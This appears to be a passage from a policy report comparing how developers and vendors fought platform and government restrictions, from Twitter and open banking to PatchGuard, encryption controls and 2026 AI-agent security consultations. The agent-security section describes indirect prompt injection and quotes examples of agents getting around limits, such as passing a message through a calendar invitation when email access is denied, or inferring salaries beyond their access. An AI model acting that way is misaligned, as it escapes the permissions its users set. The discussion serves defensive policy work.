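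Developers have more leverage when they leave a platform if its customers can leave too. A Claude subscriber could connect OpenClaw to another company's model and keep the same agent, so Anthropic risked losing the subscription as well as the traffic. A government limit that applied to every company would remove that pressure.

### Bank data and Section 1033

Unlike Twitter's developers, Plaid and the other aggregators that collect bank data for apps can cite a federal law. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 entitles customers to data about their own accounts on request, subject to rules from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data*.

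The CFPB did not finish its rule requiring banks to share customers' financial data without charge until October 2024. Bank trade groups sued the same day. After Donald Trump returned to office, the bureau asked the court to strike down its own rule, according to JD Supra's *Glimmers Of Clarity Appear Amid Open Banking Disarray*.

JPMorgan then told aggregators in July 2025 that they would have to pay for data they had typically received free, and PayPal's shares fell by as much as 6.5% on the news, according to Bloomberg Government's *JPMorgan Tells Fintechs to Pay Up for Customer Data Access*. PYMNTS's *FinTech Leaders Ask Trump to Block Banks’ ‘Account Access’ Fees* reported that Jamie Dimon, the bank's chief executive, had already told shareholders that outside companies should pay to use the banking system. The chief executive of PNC, another large bank, agreed, citing the cost of keeping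 the data secure. A fee determines who pays that cost, but it doesn't restrict what data an app can read.

Ten trade associations, including groups for financial technology, cryptocurrency, retailers, restaurants and convenience stores, supported the aggregators by signing the American Fintech Council's *AFC Letter to President Donald J. Trump to Defend Open Banking*. Shops and restaurants have long complained about card fees, so they had their own reasons to want payments made straight from bank accounts. Payments Dive reported that Donald Trump Jr. publicly supported a cryptocurrency investor's attack on JPMorgan's charges.

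On 29 July the bureau changed its mind again and asked the court to pause the case so that it could rewrite the rule instead of abolishing it. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *On Reconsideration* (2025), thinks that lobbying by aggregators and financial technology groups may have been part of the reason. If so, companies that depended on the data helped persuade a hostile regulator to change its position within weeks, which none of the social media developers came close to doing.

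They still didn't stop the fees. More business leaders appealed to Trump in August, while bank associations called their accusations misleading, according to Fortune (2025). Bloomberg Government's *JPMorgan-Plaid Data Fee Deal Shifts Open Banking Battlefield* (2025) reported that Plaid agreed in September to pay JPMorgan an undisclosed amount. Three trade groups criticised the deal, and the head of one accused large banks of imposing "unlawful tolls", according to Banking Dive (2025). The largest aggregators had come to terms with the banks while their associations were still fighting, much as Epic was willing to settle with Google on terms that other developers had not chosen.

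By November, JPMorgan also had paid agreements with Yodlee, Morningstar and Akoya, according to Reuters' *JPMorgan secures deals with fintech aggregators over fees to access data* (2025). Together with Plaid, these companies account for more than 95% of the data requests JPMorgan receives. The companies reportedly negotiated lower prices, according to EMARKETER's *How JPMorgan’s ‘open banking’ fees are playing out*, so the early guess that Plaid alone might pay up to $300 million a year may be too high.

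A federal court in Kentucky blocked enforcement of the rule in October 2025. The bureau, which expected to run out of money, planned a quick interim rule, according to Cooley's *Personal Financial Data Rights Interim Final Rule Expected Soon*. After receiving $145 million, it returned to the slower public consultation process, as Bloomberg Law's *CFPB Returns to Full Open-Banking Rewrite After Cash Infusion* (2026) reports. The largest banks' original deadline of 1 April 2026 passed without effect. Banks kept making data-sharing agreements anyway, partly because customers wanted them, according to American Banker's *On the day of a would-be deadline, open banking is in flux* (2026).

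The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sent a new open banking proposal to the White House for review in August 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026). It had not published a final rule when the largest banks restricted AI agents in October. The bureau has considered letting banks charge for data requests beyond a set number of free ones, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center*.

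The contests compare as follows:

| Restrictor | Main reason given | Organisers and allies | Forum | Result for developers | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | Consistent display, then enforcement of its rules | App makers, App.net's backers | Public protest, competing networks | Apps shut down; public services regained free access | 2012–2023 |
| Facebook | Privacy | Six4Three, academics | Courts, public criticism | Limits stayed; some large firms got extensions | 2014–2018 |
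| Reddit | Cost, unpaid use of its data | App makers, moderators | Blackout | Prices stayed; accessibility apps and moderation tools exempt | 2023 |
| Anthropic | Computing capacity | Steinberger, Morin, subscribers | Negotiation, social media, switching | Paid route from the start; further limits paused | 2026 |
| JPMorgan | Cost of providing data securely | Aggregators, financial technology and cryptocurrency groups, retailers | CFPB, White House, courts | Access kept for a fee; rule unsettled | 2025–2026 |

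Section 1033 gave the aggregators an agency to lobby and a legal argument, even while the rule was unenforceable. But they also had friends close to the president, and millions of bank customers would have noticed if their payment apps had stopped working. Selig had neither advantage, so the comparison with Reddit can't separate the effect of the law from the effect of powerful allies.

The makers of AI agents could use the same statute for only part of what they want to do, because it covers account information. The 2024 rule adds the details needed to start a payment but leaves the payment itself to other laws, according to Mondaq's *Open Banking Regulation In 2026* (2026). An agent that compares savings rates might therefore benefit, but one that moves money would need some other legal right. No comparable federal law entitles a shopping agent to read a customer's orders on Amazon.

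## Did software vendors give way when the restriction was for security?

Campaigning against a safety measure is harder than campaigning against a price, and limits on AI agents will usually come with a safety justification. Software vendors have faced several restrictions justified by security. Apple closed the core of its Mac operating system to outside code and met little resistance. Microsoft made concessions over Windows but kept its restriction. Google delayed its limits on browser extensions for years and then enforced them. The United States government restricted exports of strong encryption in the 1990s but eventually gave up most of its controls.

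### What PatchGuard blocked

The kernel is the core of an operating system and manages the computer's hardware. Code in the kernel can do anything on the machine, and if it crashes, the whole computer crashes. Ordinary programs run outside the kernel, in "user mode", and must go through it to open a file or send data. If one of them crashes, the rest of the computer keeps working. Stratechery, a technology newsletter, explains that Windows long let outside developers into the kernel. Makers of antivirus software used this access to watch every other program.

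Many of their products also "patched" the kernel, altering it while it was running. Windows uses a table of addresses to find the code for each service a program can request. An antivirus product could replace an address in the table with the address of its own code, which let it inspect each request. Malware could use the same trick to hide. Seltzer (2006), in *Security, Hypocrisy and the Kernel Patching Spat*, gives the example of Sony's copy-protection software, which had caused a scandal a year earlier by patching the kernel on customers' computers.

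Microsoft built PatchGuard into the 64-bit versions of Windows, where it checks for such changes and shuts the computer down if it finds one. Microsoft left the 32-bit versions alone, although most people still used them. Seltzer attributes this to consideration for vendors like McAfee, whose products relied on patching. Microsoft therefore restricted patching where companies had built relatively little and exempted the products they had already paid for. The exemption lost its importance as customers replaced their computers, and Windows 11 has no 32-bit version.

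PatchGuard stopped outside companies from rewriting Microsoft's own code in the kernel. They could still install drivers, software that can run inside the kernel, and use approved methods to inspect files and network traffic.

### Symantec and McAfee go to Brussels

The two largest antivirus companies, Symantec and McAfee, objected in 2006 as Microsoft prepared to release Windows Vista. Microsoft had recently started selling its own security service, OneCare. In an open letter that Stratechery reproduces, McAfee's chief executive accused Microsoft of cutting off security companies' access to the kernel. The chief executive warned that if one company both made the operating system and protected it, a single failure would affect 97% of the world's desktops.

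Seltzer called the letter dishonest because it gave the impression that PatchGuard affected every version of Vista. According to Hines (2006), in *Back in the Doghouse*, Microsoft replied that its own products would not use the kernel for security monitoring either. Microsoft also said that developers from both companies were working at its headquarters with its full-time support.

McAfee and Symantec had a better argument about Windows Security Center, a dashboard built into Vista that stayed on even when a customer bought a competing product. Two dashboards could confuse customers, and letting them turn off Microsoft's would not have exposed the kernel to malware.

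Symantec took its complaints to the European Commission, which had ruled against Microsoft in 2004 and fined it in July 2006 for failing to comply. The Commission was concerned that Vista's design could push some software makers out of the market, as CDRinfo reported. On 13 October Microsoft announced three security changes, which *Not a Great Look*, an article on the technology site Thurrott, lists:

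- new interfaces for security products to work with PatchGuard;
- a way for products with an equivalent dashboard to turn off Windows Security Center;
- promotion of outside security products on Vista's welcome screen.

CRN's *Microsoft Opening Up Vista Kernel To Security Vendors* reports that the Commission had "advised" Microsoft to make changes but had not ordered them. Five days later, McAfee and Symantec complained that Microsoft was already falling short of its promises.

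eWEEK's *Microsoft Caves on Vista Security* treated the announcement as a surrender. That is a fair description of what happened to the dashboard but not to the kernel. Symantec had wanted certified vendors to be able to install code that bypassed PatchGuard. Microsoft instead promised additional kernel interfaces and kept PatchGuard, according to Route Fifty's *Microsoft opens 64-bit Vista to security vendors* (2006).

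With the new interfaces, a security product could have Windows notify it when, for example, a program started, instead of rewriting the kernel to intercept the event. CrowdStrike, which entered the security market in 2011, writes in its *Tech Analysis* that this approach has significantly reduced instability and security problems and that all vendors now follow it. Security vendors now routinely work within the restriction that McAfee said would make computers less secure.

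### The CrowdStrike crash

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, monitors business computers for attacks and runs partly in the kernel. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent Falcon a faulty configuration file that made Falcon's driver try to read an invalid memory address. The error crashed the whole computer, and many machines crashed again each time they restarted.

CrowdStrike corrected the file after 78 minutes, but the affected computers could not stay on long enough to receive the correction, so people had to repair them individually. The crash disabled about 8.5 million computers. Airlines grounded flights, businesses could not take card payments and hospitals cancelled operations (Armangau, 2024, *European Commission denies responsibility for massive Microsoft IT outage*). The Internet Governance Project cites an estimate of $5 billion in damage.

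The driver had passed Microsoft's certification tests, but CrowdStrike could change the driver's behavior by sending it new data. CrowdStrike sent the faulty file to all its customers at once instead of trying it on a small group first.

Microsoft went ahead with PatchGuard, the security change it wanted in 2006. PatchGuard did not prevent the CrowdStrike crash because CrowdStrike used a driver, which PatchGuard had always allowed, instead of patching the kernel. This contradicts Stratechery's argument that people around the world suffered because regulators never let Microsoft make a security change it had known was necessary for two decades.

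### Did the EU force Microsoft to keep its kernel open?

After the crash, a Microsoft spokesman told the Wall Street Journal that the company could not legally wall off Windows as Apple does its own system, because of a 2009 understanding with the Commission. That understanding was separate from the 2006 concessions on Vista, but security vendors had influenced it too. Microsoft's *Statement* (2009) shows that the company agreed to disclose certain interfaces in response to their feedback.

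In paragraph 42 of the undertaking, Microsoft (2009) promised that any Windows interface used by its own security products would also be available to outside security products. If publishing an interface would create a security risk, Microsoft could leave it unpublished but had to license it royalty-free to security vendors. The paragraph does not mention the kernel.

Microsoft says it must give security vendors the same level of access it has itself. Its own security software, Microsoft Defender, uses kernel drivers, so it could not keep Defender in the kernel and exclude CrowdStrike. The Commission replied that Microsoft was free to adapt its security within competition law, and that Microsoft had never raised a security concern with the Commission, before or after the crash. On this reading, Microsoft could close the kernel to all security products, including Defender, and offer them all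 the same interfaces outside it.

The wording favours the Commission because it requires equal access, not any particular level of access. Microsoft could also have ended the undertaking by giving a year's notice, as early as December 2019, more than four years before the crash.

Microsoft's complaint is still partly justified in practice. To close the kernel, it would have had to weaken Defender or first build a good substitute for kernel access. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* explains that kernel drivers can detect threats as the computer starts, process large amounts of data quickly and resist attempts to disable them. The undertaking was voluntary, but Microsoft could not safely ignore it. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Beefs Up Interoperability Agreements* (2009) reports that the Commission had said it would monitor the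 results and take them into account in an open antitrust investigation.

The EU therefore stopped Microsoft from reserving the kernel for its own security products, but did not require it to admit any. According to Stieffatre in *Microsoft blames European legislation for global computer blackout*, the Commission also argued that competition protects customers, because when there are several suppliers, a failure at one does not affect everyone. Fewer than 1% of Windows computers crashed in July 2024, but a similar mistake could have disabled far more if they had all relied on the same product.

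### Microsoft builds a way out of the kernel

The crash gave Microsoft a much stronger case for moving security products out of the kernel, but it made competitors suspicious. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, predicted that Microsoft would use the crash to argue for locking out all outside security vendors.

Microsoft chose to work with security vendors instead. On 10 September 2024 it met them and officials from the United States and Europe to discuss how to make Windows more resilient. Dozens of vendors then helped to shape a new system, according to CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates*. Microsoft also required vendors in its partner programme to release updates gradually and watch for problems, as SecurityWeek reported in June 2025. That rule addresses CrowdStrike's mistake more directly than moving code out of the kernel does.

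The new system, the Windows endpoint security platform, became generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026. A security product can now run outside the kernel, the core of the operating system, and ask Windows to report certain events, such as a program starting or a file changing. The product can then block the action, while Microsoft's code does the work that requires kernel access. If the product causes trouble at startup, Windows has ways to recover.

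Microsoft's *What's next* lists eight products that will use the platform. Sophos and Bitdefender plan to support it in some products by the end of 2026. CrowdStrike's Falcon and a preview version of Defender should follow in the first quarter of 2027.

Twenty-eight months after the crash, Microsoft still has not imposed a general ban on security companies' kernel drivers, as IlSoftware.it's *Microsoft cambia Windows 11* points out. CrowdStrike says it will use the platform to "augment" its protection in the kernel. It has argued that a product outside the kernel may start too late to catch some malware, and that the way some ransomware encrypts files is almost impossible to monitor from outside it.

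These are serious technical objections, and Microsoft acknowledges similar advantages of kernel drivers. But CrowdStrike has also put years of work into its driver. The vendors' willingness to help build an alternative is therefore weak evidence that they would accept a ban, especially since they have so far gained a new option and given up very little.

### Why Apple had an easier time

Apple announced in 2019 that it would phase out kernel extensions, the outside code that ran in the Mac's kernel. It began restricting them in 2020, although Mac owners could still allow some by changing their security settings. CrowdStrike moved to Apple's replacement, the Endpoint Security framework, and has cited this as an example of what it would like to do on Windows.

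Apple's replacement was available before the restrictions took effect, so vendors could move their products without abandoning their customers. Apple also did not sell a competing security product to businesses, so vendors could not easily accuse it of trying to take their customers. And most security companies earned much more from Windows than from Macs, so the restrictions put less of their revenue at risk.

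Apple faced complaints when it exempted about 50 of its own apps and processes from other companies' firewalls in the version of macOS released in November 2020. Security researchers showed that malware could exploit the exemption, and Apple removed it within a few months.

### Google restricts ad blockers

Google's Chrome browser lets people install extensions, small programs that add features such as password storage or ad blocking. Many ad blockers relied on an interface called webRequest, which let an extension examine each request a page made and block it. An ad blocker could compare the request's address with its own list and cancel requests for advertisements.

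In 2018 Google proposed Manifest V3, a new set of rules for Chrome extensions. It stops most extensions from using webRequest to block anything. Instead, they must give Chrome a list of filtering rules in advance, and Chrome does the blocking. Manifest V3 also bans extensions from running code downloaded from elsewhere.

Google said that 42% of the malicious extensions it had found since January 2018 used webRequest. That shows the interface was useful to criminals, but not that removing its ability to block requests would stop them. The digital rights group EFF pointed out that extensions could still use webRequest to observe people's browsing, which is enough to steal information. The ban on downloaded code has a better security justification, because Google cannot review code that an extension fetches after approval.

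Makers of ad blockers had reason to doubt Google's motives, since the company earns most of its money from advertising. Raymond Hill, who develops the popular blocker uBlock Origin, objected that Google's proposed limit of 30,000 rules was too low for even one widely used filter list. He also warned that developers could no longer invent new ways of filtering, because their blockers could use only the kinds of rules that Chrome supported.

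Google made some concessions. It raised the limit to more than 300,000 rules in some circumstances, and it let employers keep the old form of blocking in extensions they installed on staff computers. It also postponed the end of support for most older extensions, which it had planned for January 2023, and did not begin disabling them for ordinary users until October 2024. It removed the last exception, for businesses, in mid-2025.

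By then most major ad blockers had released new versions. Hill offered uBlock Origin Lite, which has fewer features, and recommended Firefox to people who wanted the original. Karlo Lukic and Lazaros Papadopoulos compared old and new versions of several blockers in *Privacy vs. Profit* (2025) and found no significant loss in how well they blocked ads. The restriction may have done less damage than its opponents feared, partly because Google had raised the limits. But a test on current ads can't show whether blockers will keep up if advertisers change their methods.

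### Software companies defeat encryption controls

In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition, and companies needed a licence to export it. The National Security Agency wanted to keep reading foreign communications, and the FBI feared that criminals would use encryption to defeat wiretaps. In 1992 the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, negotiated easier export approval for some mass-market products with keys of 40 bits or fewer.

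An encryption key is a secret number, and an attacker who doesn't have it can try every possible number. Each additional bit doubles the work:

- 40 bits: 2<sup>40</sup>, or about 1.1 trillion possible keys;
- 56 bits: 2<sup>56</sup>, or 65,536 times as many;
- 128 bits: 2<sup>128</sup>, or about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>.

Netscape, which made the leading web browser, offered 128-bit encryption to Americans and 40-bit encryption to most foreigners. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message protected by the weaker version in eight days, using about 120 computers.

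In 1996 the US government moved commercial encryption to a less restrictive export licensing system and let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop "key recovery", a way for the authorities to obtain a customer's key. This did little to help American companies win foreign customers, who had good reason to avoid products that the government could unlock.

Large software companies campaigned against the controls through the Business Software Alliance and other groups. Their allies included civil liberties organisations, conservatives who distrusted government surveillance, and businesses that wanted to trade securely online. The companies' commercial argument was that foreign competitors would take the sales. Researchers at George Washington University supported this argument in 1999 by counting 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United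 States.

The companies could also argue that the export controls made people less safe. EFF strengthened that argument in July 1998, when it broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. The government had been offering to allow exports of 56-bit encryption as a concession.

The campaign also made progress in court and in Congress. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, persuaded a Ninth Circuit panel in May 1999 that the controls violated his freedom of speech. The court later withdrew the decision so that it could rehear the case. More than 250 members of the House, a majority, sponsored a bill to relax the controls. The bill never became law, but it made the government's position hard to maintain.

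In September 1999 the Clinton administration announced it would drop most of the restrictions. From January 2000 companies could export retail encryption products of any strength to most countries after a single government review. The government kept some reporting requirements and its bans on exports to sanctioned countries. The administration also proposed $80 million for an FBI centre to help investigators deal with encrypted evidence, which offered law enforcement another way to pursue part of its aim.

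### Why did some vendors win?

The security contests compare as follows:

| Restriction | Main reason given | Opponents and allies | Forum | Result for vendors | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard | Hidden malware | Symantec, McAfee | European Commission | Additional interfaces; ban on patching stayed | 2005–2006 |
| Windows endpoint security platform | System crashes | No organised opposition | Talks with Microsoft | New option outside the kernel; drivers still allowed | 2024–2026 |
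| Apple's kernel limits | Security and stability | Little opposition | Mostly none | Most security products moved out | 2019–2020 |
| Manifest V3 | Malicious extensions | Ad-blocker makers, EFF | Public criticism, talks with Google | Higher limits and delays; restriction enforced | 2018–2025 |
| Encryption export controls | National security, crime | Software companies, civil liberties groups | Congress, courts, White House | Most controls lifted | 1992–2000 |

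Microsoft and Google both competed with the products they restricted or lost money because of them. This conflict of interest helped Symantec much more than it helped Hill, because Symantec could take its complaint to a regulator that had just fined Microsoft and was ready to act before Vista went on sale. No competition authority stepped in to save the old form of ad blocking. A conflict of interest makes a security restriction easier to criticise, but on this evidence it won't stop a determined company unless someone with power over that company takes up the complaint.

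Foreign products helped defeat the encryption controls because they undermined the controls' purpose as well as American sales. Stopping an American company from selling strong encryption achieved little if a foreign government could buy it elsewhere. Users of uBlock Origin could also switch to Firefox, but most people stayed with Chrome. Google could still enforce its rules in Chrome no matter how many people used another browser.

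Accidents and public demonstrations helped both supporters and opponents of restrictions. The CrowdStrike crash made it much easier to argue for less code in the kernel. EFF's machine helped the software companies argue against the encryption controls, because it was evidence that the controls left people with weaker protection.

Most makers of AI agents would find it much harder to argue that a security restriction makes people less secure. Makers of encryption, antivirus software and ad blockers could argue this because their products can protect users. The maker of a shopping agent would have to rely mainly on convenience, competition and the customer's right to choose.

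The encryption companies were also the only vendors in these five cases who faced a government rule, which gave them more ways to oppose it. They could lobby Congress, join a constitutional challenge and promise economic growth to an administration that wanted Silicon Valley's support. The government still took about eight years to give way. Five cases are too few to show that governments generally give way more easily than companies, especially since encryption had unusually broad support and the controls were becoming harder to justify each year.

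## How have software companies lobbied on government limits for AI agents?

In the 1990s, software companies fought encryption controls that were already costing them sales. By contrast, the main American consultation on AI agent security, in early 2026, proposed no rule. In their replies, trade associations accepted that agents should have limited permissions, but they wanted the government to advise on those limits instead of imposing them. A New York bill that would penalise companies for sending unidentified software, including AI agents, to news websites met much sharper opposition.

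### The government asks for advice

On 8 January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked the public how to make AI agents secure. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) covers attacks such as indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent will read. It also covers agents that cause harm by pursuing the wrong goal, without any attacker. Its questions include which tools an agent should have, when a person should approve its actions, and how to limit what it can access.

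Companies had little to fear from answering the request, since the replies would inform voluntary guidelines, as NIST explained four days later in *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*. NIST also described security problems as an obstacle to the use of agents, so a company that sells agents could see the exercise as helping its sales.

More than 80 substantive comments arrived in March, according to *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Lam, 2026), a review published by the think tank Technology Policy Institute. Commenters most often recommended least privilege (giving an agent only the access its task requires), isolation from other systems, and monitoring while the agent works. Perplexity and CrowdStrike were among those who wanted at least one fixed barrier outside the model, because an attacker may get the model to ignore its own safeguards. Some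 commenters cited attacks that had defeated such safeguards more than 90% of the time.

Perplexity's support for a fixed barrier is consistent with its fight against Amazon, because Perplexity controls a barrier it builds around its own agent but not Amazon's block.

### Trade associations accept limits but not mandates

ACT, the app developers' association that has received much of its money from Apple, argued in its filing that requirements for an agent should increase with the authority a company gives it (ACT, 2026). ACT said this authority matters more than the choice of model, and that it depends on what actions the agent can take, which credentials and tools it holds, and how tightly its environment is restricted. Under this approach, an agent that reads a shop's stock levels would need only basic precautions, while one that pays the shop's suppliers would need much stronger ones.

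ACT's main worry was that small developers could not afford to comply. It cited the US defence department's cybersecurity certification, which has led some small suppliers to consider leaving the industry. Fixed costs are hardest on small companies. If a yearly security audit cost $50,000, it would take a sixth of the $300,000 that the hypothetical ordering connector earns each year, but less than 0.02% of a yearly income of $300 million.

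ACT asked for templates and a set of basic practices that most developers could follow, with stricter practices for riskier agents. It also warned against slowing the adoption of agents. Slower adoption costs the companies that sell agents money, but it may be the purpose of limits on dangerous agents.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) endorsed "strict tool restrictions" for agents. For example, an agent that reads reports should have no means of editing or deleting them. CCIA wanted a person to confirm consequential actions such as financial transfers, but not routine ones, because constant approvals would use up the time that agents save. It asked the government to define the safety results it wanted and leave the methods to industry. It thought new laws should fill only demonstrable gaps in existing ones.

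TechNet (2026), a network of technology executives, supported least privilege, sandboxes and a switch for stopping an agent. It argued that detailed mandates would soon be outdated and could lock in poor security. This is a good argument against a law that specifies one type of sandbox, since developers may find a better one within a year.

The argument is much weaker against binding rules in general. TechNet and CCIA both praise American aviation regulators for requiring results instead of dictating designs, but aircraft makers and operators still have to obey the rules. A government could likewise require companies to prevent agents from making unauthorised payments and let each company decide how.

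The Cybersecurity Coalition presented the views of companies that use and secure agents. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's summary of its filing, the coalition said that nobody can manage an agent properly without understanding its permissions, its connections and the ways it could move between systems. It wanted companies to log what agents do and be able to intervene. It also asked NIST to build on existing standards and update its guidance often. Some of these companies sell monitoring, so they would probably gain from guidance that recommends more of it.

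BSA, which fought the encryption controls as the Business Software Alliance, also wanted voluntary guidance, according to Wallsten and Lam. In *US* (2026), a short summary of its filing, BSA calls for modernising traditional cybersecurity defences without replacing them. BSA and ACT both skipped the questions about limiting the environments in which agents act. ACT discussed permissions at length in answer to other questions, so its omission isn't a sign of opposition.

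The associations' agreement on permissions could help vendors sell agents. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, NIST's report on the comments, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) found wide agreement that security concerns were keeping customers from adopting agents. A nervous bank may buy an agent that can only read balances, so a vendor can accept that limit and gain a sale. The same vendor would lose sales if a law barred agents from banking altogether, but the consultation did not ask about bans of that kind.

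Riggs and colleagues also report that commenters wanted the government to offer practical guidance, help companies share information and promote standards. Two months before the deadline for comments, NIST had announced that its guidelines would be voluntary, so it would be a mistake to credit the trade associations with keeping them that way.

Companies have a reason to lobby over the content of voluntary guidelines, because ignoring them can still hurt a business. Wallsten and Lam point out that courts may use a NIST standard to judge whether a company was negligent, government agencies may require their suppliers to follow it, and insurers may consider it when they set their terms. A tool builder that ignores such a standard would break no law but might lose its insurance or its largest customer.

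### Anthropic defends open connectors

Anthropic took much the same position as the associations on mandates, but it explained in more detail why agents need limits. Anthropic (2026) described three ways an agent could cause harm without malfunctioning or coming under attack:

- A user asks for the deletion of last month's emails and those from a certain person. The user means emails that meet both conditions, but the agent deletes every email that meets either.
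- An agent has no access to email, so it passes on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation.
- An agent has no access to the personnel system, but it works out employees' salaries from budgets and offer letters in shared storage.

The second and third examples are a problem for any rule that only lists forbidden tools. A ban on email would not stop an agent from sending messages if it could still edit a shared calendar. Anthropic recommended controls on several levels, including the model, its tools and the computing environment where it runs. It particularly emphasized the environment, which should prevent a catastrophe even if an attacker has taken over the agent.

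Anthropic nevertheless opposed mandated designs, partly because companies are still trying out many kinds of agent. It also argued that people who must approve every step will start to approve without reading. In its data on Claude Code, experienced users let the agent proceed automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupted it more often. This suggests that people supervise an agent differently as they gain experience, but it doesn't show whether they catch as many mistakes. A regulator would need to know that before dropping an approval requirement.

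Anthropic's interests on connectors are close to those of tool builders. It said that open protocols make AI companies compete on product quality and safety instead of exclusive connections, and that a few gatekeepers should not control the supply of tools. Anthropic also gains when outside companies build connectors for Claude at their own expense.

Anthropic supported small builders against a government gatekeeper, but it wanted trusted companies to vet tools, because the operator of a remotely hosted tool can change what it does after a user has approved it. It advised people to try any connector from outside its own directory in a sandbox before giving it access to real data. Small builders may therefore still need Anthropic's approval to reach cautious customers.

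Anthropic objected most strongly to private "infrastructure intermediaries" that block identified agents by default or charge them for entry. It agreed that developers should identify their agents so that website owners can tell them from malicious bots, but argued that these blocks and charges would give developers a reason to hide what their agents are. TechNet asked for similar protection. Neither named a company, but the description fits Cloudflare, which six months later began blocking agents by default on new customers' pages with advertisements.

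Anthropic accepted that individual website owners should decide how agents use their content. Its position is milder than Perplexity's view that an agent acting for a user need not be identified as an agent. Under Anthropic's principle, Amazon could still block agents from its shop.

The main positions compare as follows:

| Organisation | Limits it accepts | What it wants from the government | What it fears |
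|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | Controls that increase with an agent's authority | Templates and basic practices | High fixed costs, slower adoption |
| CCIA | Minimum permissions, approval for consequential actions | Safety goals, with methods left to industry | Overlapping laws, less innovation |
| TechNet | Least privilege, sandboxes, a way to stop an agent | Performance-based guidelines | Outdated mandates, fees for identifying agents |
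| Cybersecurity Coalition | Oversight of permissions and connections | Frequent updates to existing standards | Guidance that falls behind the technology |
| Anthropic | Least privilege, sandboxes | Security measurement and shared standards | Mandated designs, default blocking |

### New York's bill against hidden crawlers

A crawler is a program that visits websites automatically, usually to collect their content. In June 2026 New York's legislature passed the Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act to protect news organisations from crawlers that hide their identity. *Senate Bill S9934A* (New York State Senate, 2026) defines a crawler broadly, as software that "retrieves, scans, indexes, scrapes or otherwise accesses" a website or other internet source, and explicitly includes AI agents.

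If someone asks a personal agent to summarise what several local newspapers have written about a school closure, the agent counts as a crawler under this definition, even though the user could have opened the same pages by hand. The bill would not stop a properly identified agent from reading them. But it would require the company behind the agent to disclose the visit, and a newspaper that knew about the agent could block it.

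New York's ban would prohibit hidden crawlers from burdening a news source's operations or causing it economic harm. Bloomberg Government's *New York Becomes First State to Ban Bots That Scrape News Sites* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general could sue for up to $15,000 a day. At the maximum, 20 days of violations would cost the hypothetical connector firm $300,000, a year's earnings. Diane Kennedy, president of the New York News Publishers Association, said in a statement quoted in TV Technology's *New York Cracks Down on AI Bots* that news organisations could sue as well.

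Kennedy's association and the New York State Broadcasters Association lobbied for the bill. The News/Media Alliance, which had also supported Amazon against Perplexity, welcomed its passage. The publishers complain that bots visit some local news sites millions of times a day, which can overload a small publisher's servers. Automated visits also make traffic figures less useful for selling ads. The bill restricts agent access, but it protects publishers' content and income, so it is not confinement.

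On 4 June, NetChoice, a trade association that promotes free enterprise online, asked the leaders of the state Assembly to stop the bill. The Assembly passed it the next day. Much of NetChoice's letter (2026) concerns ordinary software, such as tools that compare prices, scan for security flaws or create link previews, which NetChoice argued the bill's definition would cover. NetChoice also warned that a company could face a penalty without knowing that it had visited a protected news site, and that a publisher could demand information from a company before filing a lawsuit.

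NetChoice mentions agents in a single sentence, objecting that the bill doesn't account for services that act at a customer's direction. The bill does mention AI agents, so legislators had evidently thought about them, but NetChoice argues that it leaves unclear who is responsible. The customer chooses the task, an AI developer may run the agent, and another company may supply the tool that opens the page. The Ninth Circuit settled a similar question in Amazon's case against Perplexity, deciding that the customer had accessed Amazon's computers. A tool builder in New York would want to know whether it could face the penalty for a visit that somebody else requested.

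That is a good reason to rewrite the bill, but not necessarily to abandon it. Legislators could assign responsibility to whichever company controls how the agent identifies itself. NetChoice asked for talks on a better version before the next session.

Civil-liberties groups object for quite different reasons. In August, EFF joined 18 civil society groups in asking Governor Kathy Hochul to reject the bill (Alajaji and Noble, 2026, *EFF Joins 18 Civil Rights Organizations Calling on Governor Hochul*). EFF defends anonymous crawling itself. Security researchers use it to look for threats, and EFF's own Privacy Badger, a tool that blocks online tracking, relies on it to find trackers. EFF adds that making crawlers identify themselves would not relieve overloaded servers.

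EFF is right that an identified crawler can send just as many requests as an anonymous one. But identification would help a publisher decide which crawlers to slow down or block, which could reduce the load on its servers. The harm to researchers is harder to avoid, because a company that tracks people could hide its trackers from a crawler that identified itself.

This disagreement could weaken a future campaign against limits on agents. EFF supported Perplexity in court and would be a natural ally of agent developers. But Anthropic and TechNet are willing to have agents identify themselves if websites don't punish agents for doing so. They might accept a law that required identification and banned default blocking, while EFF might still oppose it.

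### What did the governor do?

In June a spokesperson for Hochul said the governor was reviewing the crawler bill and had not taken a position, according to Government Technology (2026). The law firm Clark Hill (2026) did not expect a decision until after the November election, and thought the bill would probably change before Hochul signed it. New York's governor can agree to sign a bill if legislators promise to amend it the following year, which gives lobbyists a second chance to influence the details.

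Clark (2026) reports in *Full list* that by 23 November Hochul had signed 40 of a batch of 61 bills and vetoed the other 21. It is unclear whether the crawler bill was among them.

One of the vetoes blocked another AI bill, which would have made companies warn users that generative AI answers may be inaccurate. WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026) reports that the legislature had passed it almost unanimously. Trade groups representing companies such as OpenAI and Meta then lobbied Hochul against it and warned that it might be unconstitutional. Netflix and the Motion Picture Association also lobbied on the bill. Hochul vetoed it as too broad, partly because it could conflict with free-speech protections.

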